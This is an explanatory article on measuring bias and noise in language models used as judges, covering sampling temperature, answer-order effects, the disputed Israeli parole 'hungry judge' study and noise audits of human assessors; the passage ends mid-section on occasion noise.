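# Noise audits and tests for irrelevant influences on language models used as judges

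## Language models as judges, and what counts as an irrelevant influence

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It acts as an LLM judge when someone asks it to score, compare or decide something, such as an exam answer, another model's output or a simulated court case. The practice spread because LLM judges can cheaply assess thousands of answers that people would otherwise have to read. Like the verdicts of human assessors, theirs may depend on things that should not matter, such as which of two answers came first, and may vary by chance.

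Language model leaderboards rely heavily on LLM judges. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, where a judge compares each model's answers to 500 hard questions with a baseline model's, and a statistical procedure converts the verdicts into a ranking. Schools are also starting to use AI for marking. Singapore's education ministry offers geography teachers a tool called Markly, which drafts feedback on essays and can also give grades. Teachers check its suggestions before students see them, and one teacher interviewed in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) has chosen not to use the grades. The assessment provider No More Marking reports in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that it has used a blend of human and AI judgement to assess nearly half a million pieces of pupils' writing, most of them from schools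 in England.

The AI reviewer at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a borderline case. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that it wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers but gave no scores. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) also ruled out recommendations and left every decision to people. The reviews could still affect decisions, since 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

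### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a text containing the question or case, the material to assess and usually a rubric (a list of criteria). In pointwise judging, the model scores one item alone. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a Cambridge-led test of essay marking in which the simplest prompt described the model as an experienced examiner at a named university, and the model returned a mark out of 100. In pairwise judging, the model chooses between two items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical template, in which the judge compares two responses for helpfulness, accuracy and depth and must output A, B or C, where C means a tie. In listwise judging, the model scores or ranks several items together. For example, given four summaries of a news story, it might return the order C, A, D,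 B.

Researchers can convert one format into another. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) turns scores and ranks into pairwise preferences by checking which of two answers scored or ranked higher. Converted preferences may differ from those a model gives when it compares the answers directly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of good answers. When the models scored the answers separately, the two averages in a pair were only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale, but the models often picked a winner when they saw both answers together.

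Yagubyan defines a judging trial as a random mapping from an input $(q, r_A, r_B, p, \theta)$ to a verdict, where $q$ is the question, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the answers, $p$ is the wording of the prompt, and $\theta$ stands for settings such as the choice of model and the order of the answers. The merit of the answers depends only on $q$, $r_A$ and $r_B$. If rewording $p$ without altering its meaning, or changing $\theta$, shifts the verdict, then something other than merit caused the shift. Some features of the answers themselves, such as length, may or may not be part of their merit.

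### Why the same request can give different verdicts

Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns every possible token a number $z_i$. Software converts these numbers into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, and draws one token at random, which is called sampling. $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a judge is about to write "A" or "B" and the number for "A" is higher by one. It writes "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but the output can still vary. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced this variation mainly to server load. A busy server processes more requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, so rounding errors differ slightly. These differences can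 change which token is chosen when two are almost tied.

The effect of temperature depends on the judge and the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.3% and 13.9% of the verdicts on a pair fell outside the majority at temperature 1, against 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so these rates may reflect an effect of order as well as chance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 across 11 judges. The higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation among reruns, but it barely changed how harshly the judges scored on average, moving their severity by no more than 9 points in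 1,000.

### Bias and noise

That contrast is between noise and bias. Bias is error or influence that pushes verdicts in one direction on average. Noise is unwanted variation among verdicts on the same case. Suppose an essay deserves 60 marks out of 100 and two judges, P and Q, each mark it five times.

| Judge | Marks | Average | Bias | Noise squared | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
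| P | 65, 66, 66, 66, 67 | 66 | 6 | 0.4 | 36.4 |
| Q | 52, 55, 60, 65, 68 | 60 | 0 | 35.6 | 35.6 |

The last column is the average of the squared distances between the marks and 60. By that measure the judges are about equally bad, for opposite reasons. The columns fit together because of an identity. Write $x_i$ for the marks, $\bar{x}$ for their average and $t$ for the mark that the essay deserves. Each error splits into two pieces, $x_i - t = (\bar{x} - t) + (x_i - \bar{x})$. When one squares both sides and averages over the $n$ marks, the cross term disappears, since deviations from an average add up to zero. What remains is

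$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = (\bar{x} - t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2,$$

or mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where noise is the standard deviation of the marks. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did much to popularise the distinction, called the equation completely trivial and yet extremely important in an interview, Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Part of its importance is practical. Averaging several runs shrinks noise and leaves bias where it was, so five runs of Q give the right mark and five runs of P give 66 with great confidence. *LLM Judges as Raters* reached the same conclusion about real essay scores: "replication sharpens a biased estimate."

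Noise can also be measured without knowing the correct mark. If the essay deserved 66, P would have no bias and Q would have a bias of −6, but the spread of each judge's marks would be unchanged. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare this to looking at the back of a shooting target, where the bullet holes show how scattered the shots are even though the bull's-eye is out of sight. The AAAI organisers could therefore test their reviewer's consistency by running it several times on the same inputs, without knowing what a perfect review would contain. Average error can't be computed without a value for $t$, because it is a distance from $t$.

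OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026) reports a Cambridge-led marking test that contains both kinds of measurement. The project team had three models re-mark 100 psychology essays over five days. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Measuring this consistency required no human marks. The team also found that, on average, every model gave several points less to essays with a human mark of 75 and several points more to essays with a human mark of 50. This shows a bias toward the middle only if the human marks are correct, which the team stated as a working assumption. Some of the difference would appear even with a flawless judge, because human marks are noisy too. Some essays with the highest marks were lucky, and any second assessor would tend to mark those lower.

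Law exams pose the same difficulty. Eric Posner, a law professor who helped run a study in which a model regraded such exams, doubts that an objective grade exists. He thinks each exam probably has "a distribution of reasonable grades" (University of Chicago Law School, *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*). If he is right, $t$ is a range, and a model whose grade differs from the professor's but is still within the range has made no clear error.

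### What makes an influence irrelevant

An extraneous factor is a feature of the input or setting that, by a standard stated in advance, should not change the verdict. An experiment can show that a factor changes verdicts, but no measurement can establish that it shouldn't. That is a normative claim, which has to be argued from what the verdict is for.

The order in which a program happens to print two answers is usually an irrelevant influence on a judge. It carries no information about either answer, and a person who wants the better answer wants the same one in either order. The exceptions are somewhat contrived, such as a contest whose rules favour the earlier entry in a tie.

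Length is harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Padding should not raise an essay's score, but a longer answer may cover more of the question, and a reader who asked for two sentences has good reason to mark down two pages. Some respondents to the AAAI survey complained that the AI reviews were longer than they wanted, and it would be strange to call that complaint a bias. An auditor who tests for length therefore has to specify what kind, such as words that add no content rather than word count alone.

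A defendant's remorse is arguably relevant when a court sets a criminal sentence. People who think sentences should reflect the risk of reoffending may treat remorse as evidence about that risk, while people who think punishment should depend only on the act, or who doubt that courts can tell real remorse from feigned, will want to ignore it. If a test found that an LLM judge gave longer sentences to unrepentant defendants, the two groups would agree on the result but disagree about whether it revealed a defect. Presumably neither group would use remorse to decide what a statute means, so the same fact can be relevant to one question in a case and irrelevant to another.

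An auditor has to decide which features are improper influences before seeing which ones affect the verdicts. An auditor who decides afterwards can make almost any judge look biased or unbiased. Whether variation counts as noise also depends on a standard. Kahneman defined noise as "unwanted variability" and had in mind organisations that mean to decide consistently. Disagreement among film reviewers isn't noise in this sense, because nobody wants them all to agree.

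Suppose two versions of a case differ only in a factor that is irrelevant under the standard, so both deserve the same score, $t$. If an LLM judge's average score is $t + b_1$ for one version and $t + b_2$ for the other, the difference between the averages is $b_1 - b_2$. Because the unknown $t$ cancels, an auditor can measure whether and how much the factor shifts verdicts without knowing the right verdict, but can't tell which version's average was closer to it. If the standard is wrong and the two versions deserve different scores, the deserved scores don't cancel, and the measured "bias" may not be bias at all.

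### Observing a factor and changing it

An auditor can look for such an influence in existing verdicts by checking whether they correlate with the suspected factor. OpRaise found a small positive correlation between the length of essays and the marks models gave them. Length itself may have raised the marks, but students who know more may also write more and earn higher marks for their knowledge. Knowledge would then be a confounder, something that affects both the suspected factor and the verdict, so that the two correlate without one causing the other.

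OpRaise partly addresses this worry. Human marks for the same essays had almost no relation to length, whereas we would expect one if the better students had written more. This makes it more plausible that length affects the models directly. It does not settle the matter, since human marks measure knowledge imperfectly and the essays ranged from supervised exams to coursework, which could affect both length and marks. Similar confounders are central to the argument over a well-known study of Israeli parole hearings, which relied on observed rulings.

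The alternative is for the auditor to give the judge a counterfactual pair, two versions of one case that differ only in the factor under test. If a padded essay outscores the original, the student's knowledge cannot explain the difference, because both versions contain the same student's argument. LLM judges suit this method unusually well because a model that receives the padded copy in a fresh conversation has no record of the original, whereas a human examiner who has just marked the original will recognise the copy.

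Changing only one thing at a time is difficult. Padding an essay makes it longer but also less concise, and a judge might reasonably penalise the lack of concision. Order is also hard to isolate, because the second answer is normally labelled B. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, found that eight models, from 2025 or earlier, chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. This preference could come from the label, the position or both. When Padolsey used neutral labels such as "ID_123" instead, the preference shrank by 4 to 7 percentage points but often remained, which suggests that both the label and the position played some part.

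Even when two versions of a request differ only in the feature being tested, a judge's verdicts on them can differ by chance. If a judge gives its less common verdict on a question 14% of the time, close to the average in Yagubyan's experiment at temperature 1, two runs of the identical request will disagree with probability $2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86$, or about 24%. On such a question, a single changed verdict after a swap is weak evidence that the swap had an effect. The auditor has to show that the two versions disagree more often than two copies of the same version do.

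## The Israeli parole study and the dispute over case order

The best-known claim that an extraneous factor sways expert judges comes from a study of parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, reported that prisoners were far more likely to receive a favourable ruling when their cases came up soon after the judge's food break. This became known as the "hungry judge" effect. Kahneman, who had edited the paper for its journal, wrote in a bestseller that fatigue and hunger probably both played a role. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, counted more than 1,400 citations by October 2021 and found that writers on law and artificial intelligence often use the study to argue for automated decision aids. The main critics accept that the rate of favourable rulings fell during each session, but disagree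 with Danziger and his colleagues about the cause.

### What the study measured

Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two parole boards, which handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions. A ruling counted as favourable if the judge accepted the prisoner's request, which was usually for parole but sometimes for a change in terms, such as the removal of a tracking device. Postponements counted as unfavourable, because the prisoner's situation stayed the same. By this count the judges turned down 64% of requests.

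At the start of a session, about 65% of rulings favoured the prisoner. The share fell to nearly zero before the break and jumped back to about 65% after it. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions deplete a judge's mental resources, and that a depleted judge takes the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusing did seem easier, since favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average, compared with 5.21 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long.

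Differences between the prisoners might have produced the same pattern, so the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay fixed. Their model gave each judge a separate baseline and included the severity of the crime, the months served, previous imprisonments, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. It also included nine markers, one for each of the first three cases in each of the day's three sessions. In one version, six of these markers were positive and statistically significant at the 5% level. The largest was for the first case after lunch, whose odds of success were about 18 times those of a case later than third in the same session.

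The regression showed that judges who had already granted many requests were more likely to grant the next one. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that judges refused everyone once they had filled a daily quota of favourable rulings. A quota would have made them less likely to grant the next request.

That result also counts against the proposed explanation. Using the original data, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) pointed out in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* that if granting parole is the more tiring choice, a judge who has granted several requests should be more depleted, and so more likely to refuse. When they assumed that all judges tire in the same way, the data strongly contradicted this prediction. When they let each judge tire differently, the data clearly contradicted it for only some of the judges. They concluded that there was little support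 for this particular theory, though fatigue in a looser sense could still affect rulings. Another possible explanation is that similar cases arrived together, which would tend to make favourable rulings follow one another and would mean that the order was not random.

### Why the researchers trusted the order

A regression can adjust only for recorded features, so Danziger and colleagues also argued from how the hearings worked. The judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case, and the type of case just decided did not predict whether a break followed. With rare exceptions, the order of cases depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Lawyers waited in a room where they could not see the hearings, and left through a different door. When the researchers surveyed samples of lawyers and board members, neither group knew that position made a difference.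 The recorded features of prisoners were also not systematically related to position within a session.

These facts make deliberate manipulation unlikely. They are weaker evidence against accidental sorting, because an administrative routine can send weak cases to the end of a session without anyone intending it or noticing.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard described such a routine in a letter to the same journal later in 2011. They had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, reanalysed the original data and collected 227 further decisions. According to their interviews, a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and within each session it usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Unrepresented prisoners made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer, according to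 figures Chatziathanasiou quotes from the letter. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suggested that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

Such a routine would make the success rate fall even if judges never tired, but it could explain only part of the fall. If a board heard every prisoner with a lawyer before any prisoner without one, the success rate would drop from 35% to 15% during the session. The actual fall was from 65% to almost nothing, so something else would have to explain the rest, such as lawyers presenting their best cases first.

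The original authors replied that too few lawyers had several clients for this to matter. They also denied that the order depended on which prison the prisoners came from, although they had data on this for only five of the 50 days. When they added legal representation to their regression, case order and the meal break remained "robust predictors" of the ruling. As Chatziathanasiou notes, they did not report whether the effect of order shrank. This was the most important information for settling the dispute, since an effect can shrink by half and still be statistically significant.

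Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 newly collected parole rulings from the same setting, made on 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. Prisoners in the first three positions were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who came later, which supports the critics' description. Prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole, after adjustment for other recorded features. As a rough estimate, lawyers therefore account for only about three points of the gap between early and later cases in these data ($0.17 \times 18 \approx 3$). The other 11 features they checked did not vary systematically with position.

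The parties never agreed on who or what set the order of cases. Danziger and colleagues said that it depended on when lawyers arrived, while Weinshall-Margel and Shapard said that it depended on prisons and representation. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set the order at random, though traffic sometimes disrupted the plan. A rule based on lawyers' arrival also would not determine when prisoners without lawyers were heard, and about 60% of the prisoners in the newer data had no lawyer. Daljord and colleagues found only weak links between a case's position and the recorded features in the original data, but they treated random order as an assumption that those data could not test.

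### How a tireless judge could produce a similar curve

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires and decides every case on its merits. He showed that even if cases queue at random, the ones heard late in a session may be an unusual selection, because the judge decides when to stop.

1. He generated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling, the same share as in the real data.
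2. He gave each case a hearing time. Favourable cases took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, with random variation around both averages (a standard deviation of two minutes).
3. The judge worked through the queue with a limit of 60 minutes per session. If the next case would have run past the limit, the judge took a break and heard that case first in the next session.
4. He calculated the share of favourable rulings at each position, as the original researchers had done.

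The share of favourable rulings fell steeply during a session and recovered after the break. The cause is selective dropout, in which favourable cases were more likely than unfavourable ones to be missing from the late positions in a session.

Suppose that five minutes remain. Only 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, against 46% of unfavourable ones. Out of every 100 cases that might come next, 36 are favourable and 64 unfavourable, so $0.12 \times 36 = 4.3$ favourable cases and $0.46 \times 64 = 29.4$ unfavourable ones would go ahead. The favourable share of the cases that the judge actually hears is therefore

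$$\frac{4.3}{4.3 + 29.4} \approx 13\%.$$

The same calculation for other amounts of remaining time gives the following figures.

| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of cases heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 8 | 62% | 92% | 28% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 4 | 5% | 27% | 9% |

The cases that do not fit before a break explain why the rate of favourable rulings recovers after it. With five minutes left, about 32 favourable and 35 unfavourable cases out of the 100 would be too long. One of these opens the next session, so the chance that the session begins with a favourable ruling is about 48%, compared with the base rate of 36%.

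The simulated judge has to know roughly how long the next case will take but need not know its outcome. Danziger and colleagues said that judges learned nothing about a case until the prisoner appeared. Glöckner thought that the judges might still have noticed some cue, such as the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer, since the researchers did not control the setting.

How far the curve falls also depends on how much hearing times vary. The real standard deviations were about five minutes, rather than the two minutes assumed in the simulation. Glöckner ran another version with more widely spread, skewed times and reported similar conclusions, but the formula he gives for those times implies a gentler decline. With five minutes left, about 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable ones would fit, so the favourable share would fall to 28%. The expected share would never go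 below 25%, however little time was left. Time management can therefore produce a clear downward slope, but with realistic hearing times it does not easily bring the rate close to zero.

### Dropping the last cases

Danziger and colleagues graphed only the first 95% of the data from each session, a form of censoring, because few sessions were long enough to supply cases at the latest positions. When Glöckner removed the last 5% of rulings from each simulated session, the decline became steeper.

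Censoring can create a slope even when the judge has no foresight at all. Imagine a judge who starts every case as it comes and stops only after running over the time limit. If cases are independent of one another, there is no slope in the full data. Whether the judge reaches a tenth case depends on how long the first nine took, which has no bearing on whether the tenth prisoner deserves parole. But the case in progress when time runs out is more likely to be a long one, simply because long cases take up more of the clock. With the recorded averages, the chance that it is favourable is about

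$$\frac{0.36 \times 7.37}{0.36 \times 7.37 + 0.64 \times 5.21} \approx 44\%,$$

instead of 36%. A researcher who discards final cases therefore discards too many favourable ones, and the late positions look harsher than they were. When Glöckner combined this kind of censoring with a slight correlation between successive rulings, the rate fell by roughly 15 percentage points over a session, although the simulated judge had no foresight.

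Censoring probably didn't have this large an effect in the real study. Danziger and colleagues mention the cut when they describe their graphs, not their regressions. They may also have cut the highest positions across all days rather than the final case of each session, which would shorten the curve without bending the rest. The best evidence comes from Daljord and colleagues, who redrew the graph from the original data with a different rule. They kept every position for which a session had at least two cases, and the rate still fell from about 60% to about zero. The cut at 95% therefore can't have created the whole decline, although the last points on such a graph rest on very few cases.

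Glöckner listed several findings that his account did not explain. His simulated sessions began with about 45% favourable rulings, compared with about 65% in the real data. The real rate was also high at the start of the day, when a judge could not plausibly have carried over a case from an earlier session. He estimated that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points.

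### The argument from effect size

Some critics think the original effect was simply too big to be psychological. Glöckner expressed its size as $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If 65% of rulings are favourable at the start of a session and 5% at the end, the odds of a favourable ruling differ by a factor of

$$\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.05/0.95} \approx 35,$$

and a standard conversion gives $d = \ln(35) \times \sqrt{3}/\pi \approx 1.96$. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large. In a replication of a laboratory experiment on mental depletion, 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found an effect of 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

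The psychologist Daniel Lakens, whom Chatziathanasiou quotes, compared an effect size of about 2 to the height difference between young Dutch men and women. If hunger impaired people this much, he wrote, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". He concluded that one should dismiss the finding.

This is a good argument against the claim that hunger or depletion caused the entire drop, but a weaker one for dismissing the finding altogether, because a modest real effect combined with confounding would look equally implausible. The comparison with laboratory tasks is also inexact, because $d$ measures a change in performance relative to the differences between people in those experiments, but a change in leniency relative to the differences between cases in the parole data. If a board hears many borderline cases, a small change in leniency can reverse a large share of its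 rulings.

The value of $d$ also depends heavily on the last few positions, where little data remains. Meier and colleagues found that the parole rate fell from about 60% to about 30% in their newer set of rulings. By the same conversion, that is an effect of about 0.7, which is still surprisingly large but no longer large enough for Lakens's comparison to apply.

### Later evidence from courts

Meier and colleagues' study of newer Israeli rulings is the closest thing to a replication. After adjusting for the judge, the session, the day of the week and the recorded features of prisoners, they estimated that each later position in the case order lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.32. They said the original study's cut at 95% might be one reason why they found a smaller decline. They had a stake in the order being effectively random, because they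 used it to estimate how early release affects reoffending.

They also tested Glöckner's account. If judges avoided long cases before a break, hearings should get shorter as a session goes on. The researchers found no such trend, but their margin of error includes a decrease of about a quarter of a minute per position, or more than two minutes over ten positions. They also showed that the decline in favorable rulings persisted when they removed the last case of every session. This does not rule out Glöckner's account, because he had found that removing final cases can itself produce such a decline.

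Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, used far more data and explained the order of cases more clearly. They studied 96,318 arraignments in a large American city between 2010 and 2015, in which 41 judges decided whether to release defendants unconditionally before trial. Defendants generally appeared in the order in which they were arrested, and meal breaks were scheduled, so judges could not easily end a session early to avoid a long case.

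The raw release rate dropped by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., mostly because of changes in who appeared. To adjust for such changes, the researchers built one model of how the features of cases varied with the time of day and another of how release depended on those features and on time. Their method gives a reliable estimate if either model is correct, as long as the data include every feature that affects both the timing and the ruling. After adjustment, the rate fell by about 6 points between 10 a.m. and the lunch break at 1 p.m., and by about the same amount between 6 p.m. and the dinner break at 9:15 p.m. It barely changed in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

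Meals had no visible effect on the release rate. It was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before (95% confidence interval −2 to 3). A rebound like the one in the Israeli study would have been obvious. In the 39,157 cases with records of what the prosecutor had requested, judges were also no more likely to agree with the prosecutor later in a session, as they might have been if agreeing took less effort.

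Fatigue may matter more in some proceedings than in others. Hemrajani and Hobert's *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (2024) examined all traffic cases heard in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2019 and 2020. At arraignment hearings, judges were less likely to dismiss charges at the end of a court session than at the beginning, but this pattern did not appear at trial hearings.

*Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects in High-Stakes Legal Decisions* (Plonsky, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found an order effect in the opposite direction in 386,109 asylum decisions by American immigration judges and 20,796 jury decisions from eighteenth-century London. In both settings, decisions became more lenient later in the sequence and the change persisted over breaks, which fatigue does not predict. The researchers proposed that people want to be, or to look, consistent, and so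 drift towards the side more likely to challenge their decisions. The leniency effect was stronger among more experienced decision makers, which fits that explanation better than fatigue.

### "Overestimated" and "absent" are different claims

Glöckner concluded that the original study overestimated the effect of order and depletion, but he said that his simulations did not rule out such an effect. Meier and colleagues think the effect is real but weaker than the original study suggested, and Shroff and Vamvourellis think that any effect of fatigue in the court they studied was small. Chatziathanasiou concluded from the evidence he reviewed that "there is no 'hungry judge' effect", and Lakens rejected the original finding outright.

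There is a strong case that the original study overestimated the effect of order. In new data from the same setting, two of the original researchers and their colleagues found a drop about half as large, and both unrepresented prisoners and time management would inflate the original estimate. The case for no effect at all is much weaker. Chatziathanasiou shows that the original study fails to establish an effect of order, but that is not evidence that the effect is zero. His doubts about hunger in particular are better supported. None of the parole data separate eating from resting or from the passage of a session, and the American court, where researchers could look closely at what happened around lunch, showed no benefit from the meal.

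### Who assigned the order, and which cases are missing

An auditor testing whether order affects verdicts should first find out how each case got its place. It helps if the recorded features of cases look balanced across the order, but an account of the procedure is better, especially if it covers every case. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of credit decisions at a bank, an electronic workflow system assigned applications to officers, who could not influence the sequence. The researchers also tested whether the time of a decision predicted repayment of the loan. If riskier applications had tended to arrive at certain hours, repayment rates would have differed by hour, even if the application forms showed no difference. The parole researchers had no comparable measure of which prisoners deserved release.

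An auditor can do even better with an LLM judge by assigning the case order at random, just as researchers who give real judges an invented case can control what each judge sees.

Random assignment does not prevent bias from cases that later drop out of the data. Meier and colleagues excluded 779 of their 2,360 cases because the judge had postponed the decision. Postponements were more common at later positions, so they repeated the analysis with postponements counted as refusals and got similar results. Shroff and Vamvourellis had no records of cases that ended at arraignment with a dismissal or a guilty plea. If tired judges dismiss fewer charges, as the Arkansas results suggest they may, more weak cases will stay in the data later in a session. The release rate among the remaining cases could then hold steady or rise even as judges became harsher.

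Late positions also come disproportionately from long sessions. Suppose 50 sessions reach a fifth case but only four reach a twentieth. The judge got through 20 cases in those four sessions partly because most of them were quick refusals, so comparing position 20 with position 5 mixes the effect of order with differences between sessions. An auditor can avoid this by fixing the number of cases in advance and comparing positions only across complete sessions. This is easy with an LLM judge, but the auditor still has to count the requests that return no usable verdict. If long cases fail more often when they come late, a program that skips failures without recording them will leave too few long cases in late positions and recreate Glöckner's artefact.

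## Noise audits of human judges

Each Israeli parole request received only one ruling, so nobody can know how a different judge would have treated the same prisoner. In a noise audit, several judges decide identical cases independently, and the spread of their answers shows how much a verdict depends on which judge gives it. Researchers ran studies like this on criminal sentencing in the 1970s, and Kahneman and his co-authors later named the method and used it in companies.

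### How to run an audit

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes audits at two financial services organisations whose staff put dollar values on moderately complex cases. Managers wrote the case files so that the cases would resemble real work. The researchers also wanted the managers to see the audit as their own, so that they would act on an unwelcome result. About 70 professionals took part at one organisation and about 50 at the other. Each spent roughly half a day valuing two to four cases, following their normal routine.

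The employees had to judge the cases independently. They all worked on the same day so that no one could hear about the cases in advance, and the researchers did not tell them that the study was about reliability, in case they colluded. If employees had compared notes, their answers would probably have been more similar, and the audit would have understated how much a customer's result depends on which employee happens to handle the file.

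The researchers then calculated the gap between the two answers from every pair of employees who had judged the same case, as a percentage of the pair's average. For example, assessments of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400 and average $800, so the gap is 50%. The noise index for the case is the average gap over all pairs.

Executives interviewed before the audit guessed that their professionals would differ by 5% to 10%, which they considered acceptable for matters of judgement. The average index was 48% at one organisation and 60% at the other, and no case at either had an index below 34%. Experience made little difference, as the averages were 46% and 62% among professionals with at least five years in the job.

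Some variation is inevitable wherever people use judgement, so an index of 48% is hard to interpret alone. Asking for a guess before the result is known also records how much disagreement the organisation is willing to tolerate, which makes it awkward to decide afterwards that 48% was acceptable.

### The insurance underwriters

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe the best-known result, from a large insurance company, in the book *Noise*. When a client asks the company for a quote, any qualified underwriter who is free may set the premium. Claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will eventually cost, are assigned cases the same way. Executives prepared five cases for each group, and each employee judged two or three of them. Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise’*, dates the study to 2015 and puts the number of underwriters at 48.

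Most of the company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by 10% or less. When the researchers asked 828 senior executives in various industries a similar question, the median answer was 10%. The actual median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. A 55% difference means, for example, that one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another quotes $16,700.

Nobody knew the correct premium for any of the cases, but the company could still tell that it was losing money. A quote that is too high drives a client to a competitor and one that is too low brings in a bad contract, so the two mistakes do not cancel out. One senior executive estimated the annual cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but the audit itself measured only disagreement.

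The median also does not show why the underwriters disagreed. Some may have charged more than their colleagues for everything, and the company could ask them to charge less. Or they may have disagreed about which risks were dangerous, which a general instruction to charge less would not fix. An auditor can distinguish these possibilities by having the same judges all decide the same set of cases.

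### Level noise and pattern noise

Suppose that three judges each sentence the same three offenders, with the following results in years.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge B | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Judge C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Case average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

System noise is the spread within each column, where different judges sentence the same case. In case 1, the sentences are 3 years below, 1 year above and 2 years above the case average, and the squares of these differences add up to 14. The squares for cases 2 and 3 add up to 6 and 8. Dividing the total of 28 by the nine sentences gives a variance of 3.11.

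Level noise is the spread of the judges' averages. Judge A's average is 2 years below the overall average of 5 years, B's is equal to it and C's is 2 years above it, so the variance is $(4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67$.

Pattern noise is the part of the noise that differences in the judges' overall harshness don't explain. A is 2 years more lenient than average, so we would expect A to give 2, 3 and 4 years. A actually gave 1, 4 and 4, so the deviations are −1, +1 and 0. B's deviations are +1, −1 and 0, and C's are all 0. The squares of these nine deviations add up to 4, so their average is 0.44.

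The two parts add up to the whole, because 2.67 + 0.44 = 3.11. This is true of any complete table. Write $x_{ij}$ for the sentence that judge $i$ gives in case $j$, $\bar{x}_{\cdot j}$ for the average in that case, $\bar{x}_{i \cdot}$ for the judge's own average and $\bar{x}$ for the average of all the sentences. Then

$$x_{ij} - \bar{x}_{\cdot j} = (\bar{x}_{i \cdot} - \bar{x}) + (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_{\cdot j} - \bar{x}_{i \cdot} + \bar{x}).$$

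The first bracket is the judge's general harshness and the second is the deviation specific to that judge and case. As in the split of error into bias and noise, squaring both sides and averaging removes the cross term, which leaves

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2.$$

Only the squares add up. In years, the three quantities are 1.76, 1.63 and 0.67.

In this court, level noise makes up 86% of the variance. If Judge A added two years to every sentence and Judge C subtracted two, most of the disagreement would disappear. The same correction would be nearly useless in a court where the judges had similar averages but one was hard on fraud and another on robbery.

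### Why one verdict per judge and case is not enough

Judge A gave the first offender a year less than A's general leniency would predict. Perhaps A always goes easy on that kind of crime. Or perhaps A was in a good mood and would have given three years on another day. The book calls the lasting part stable pattern noise and the passing part occasion noise, and their squares add up in the same way:

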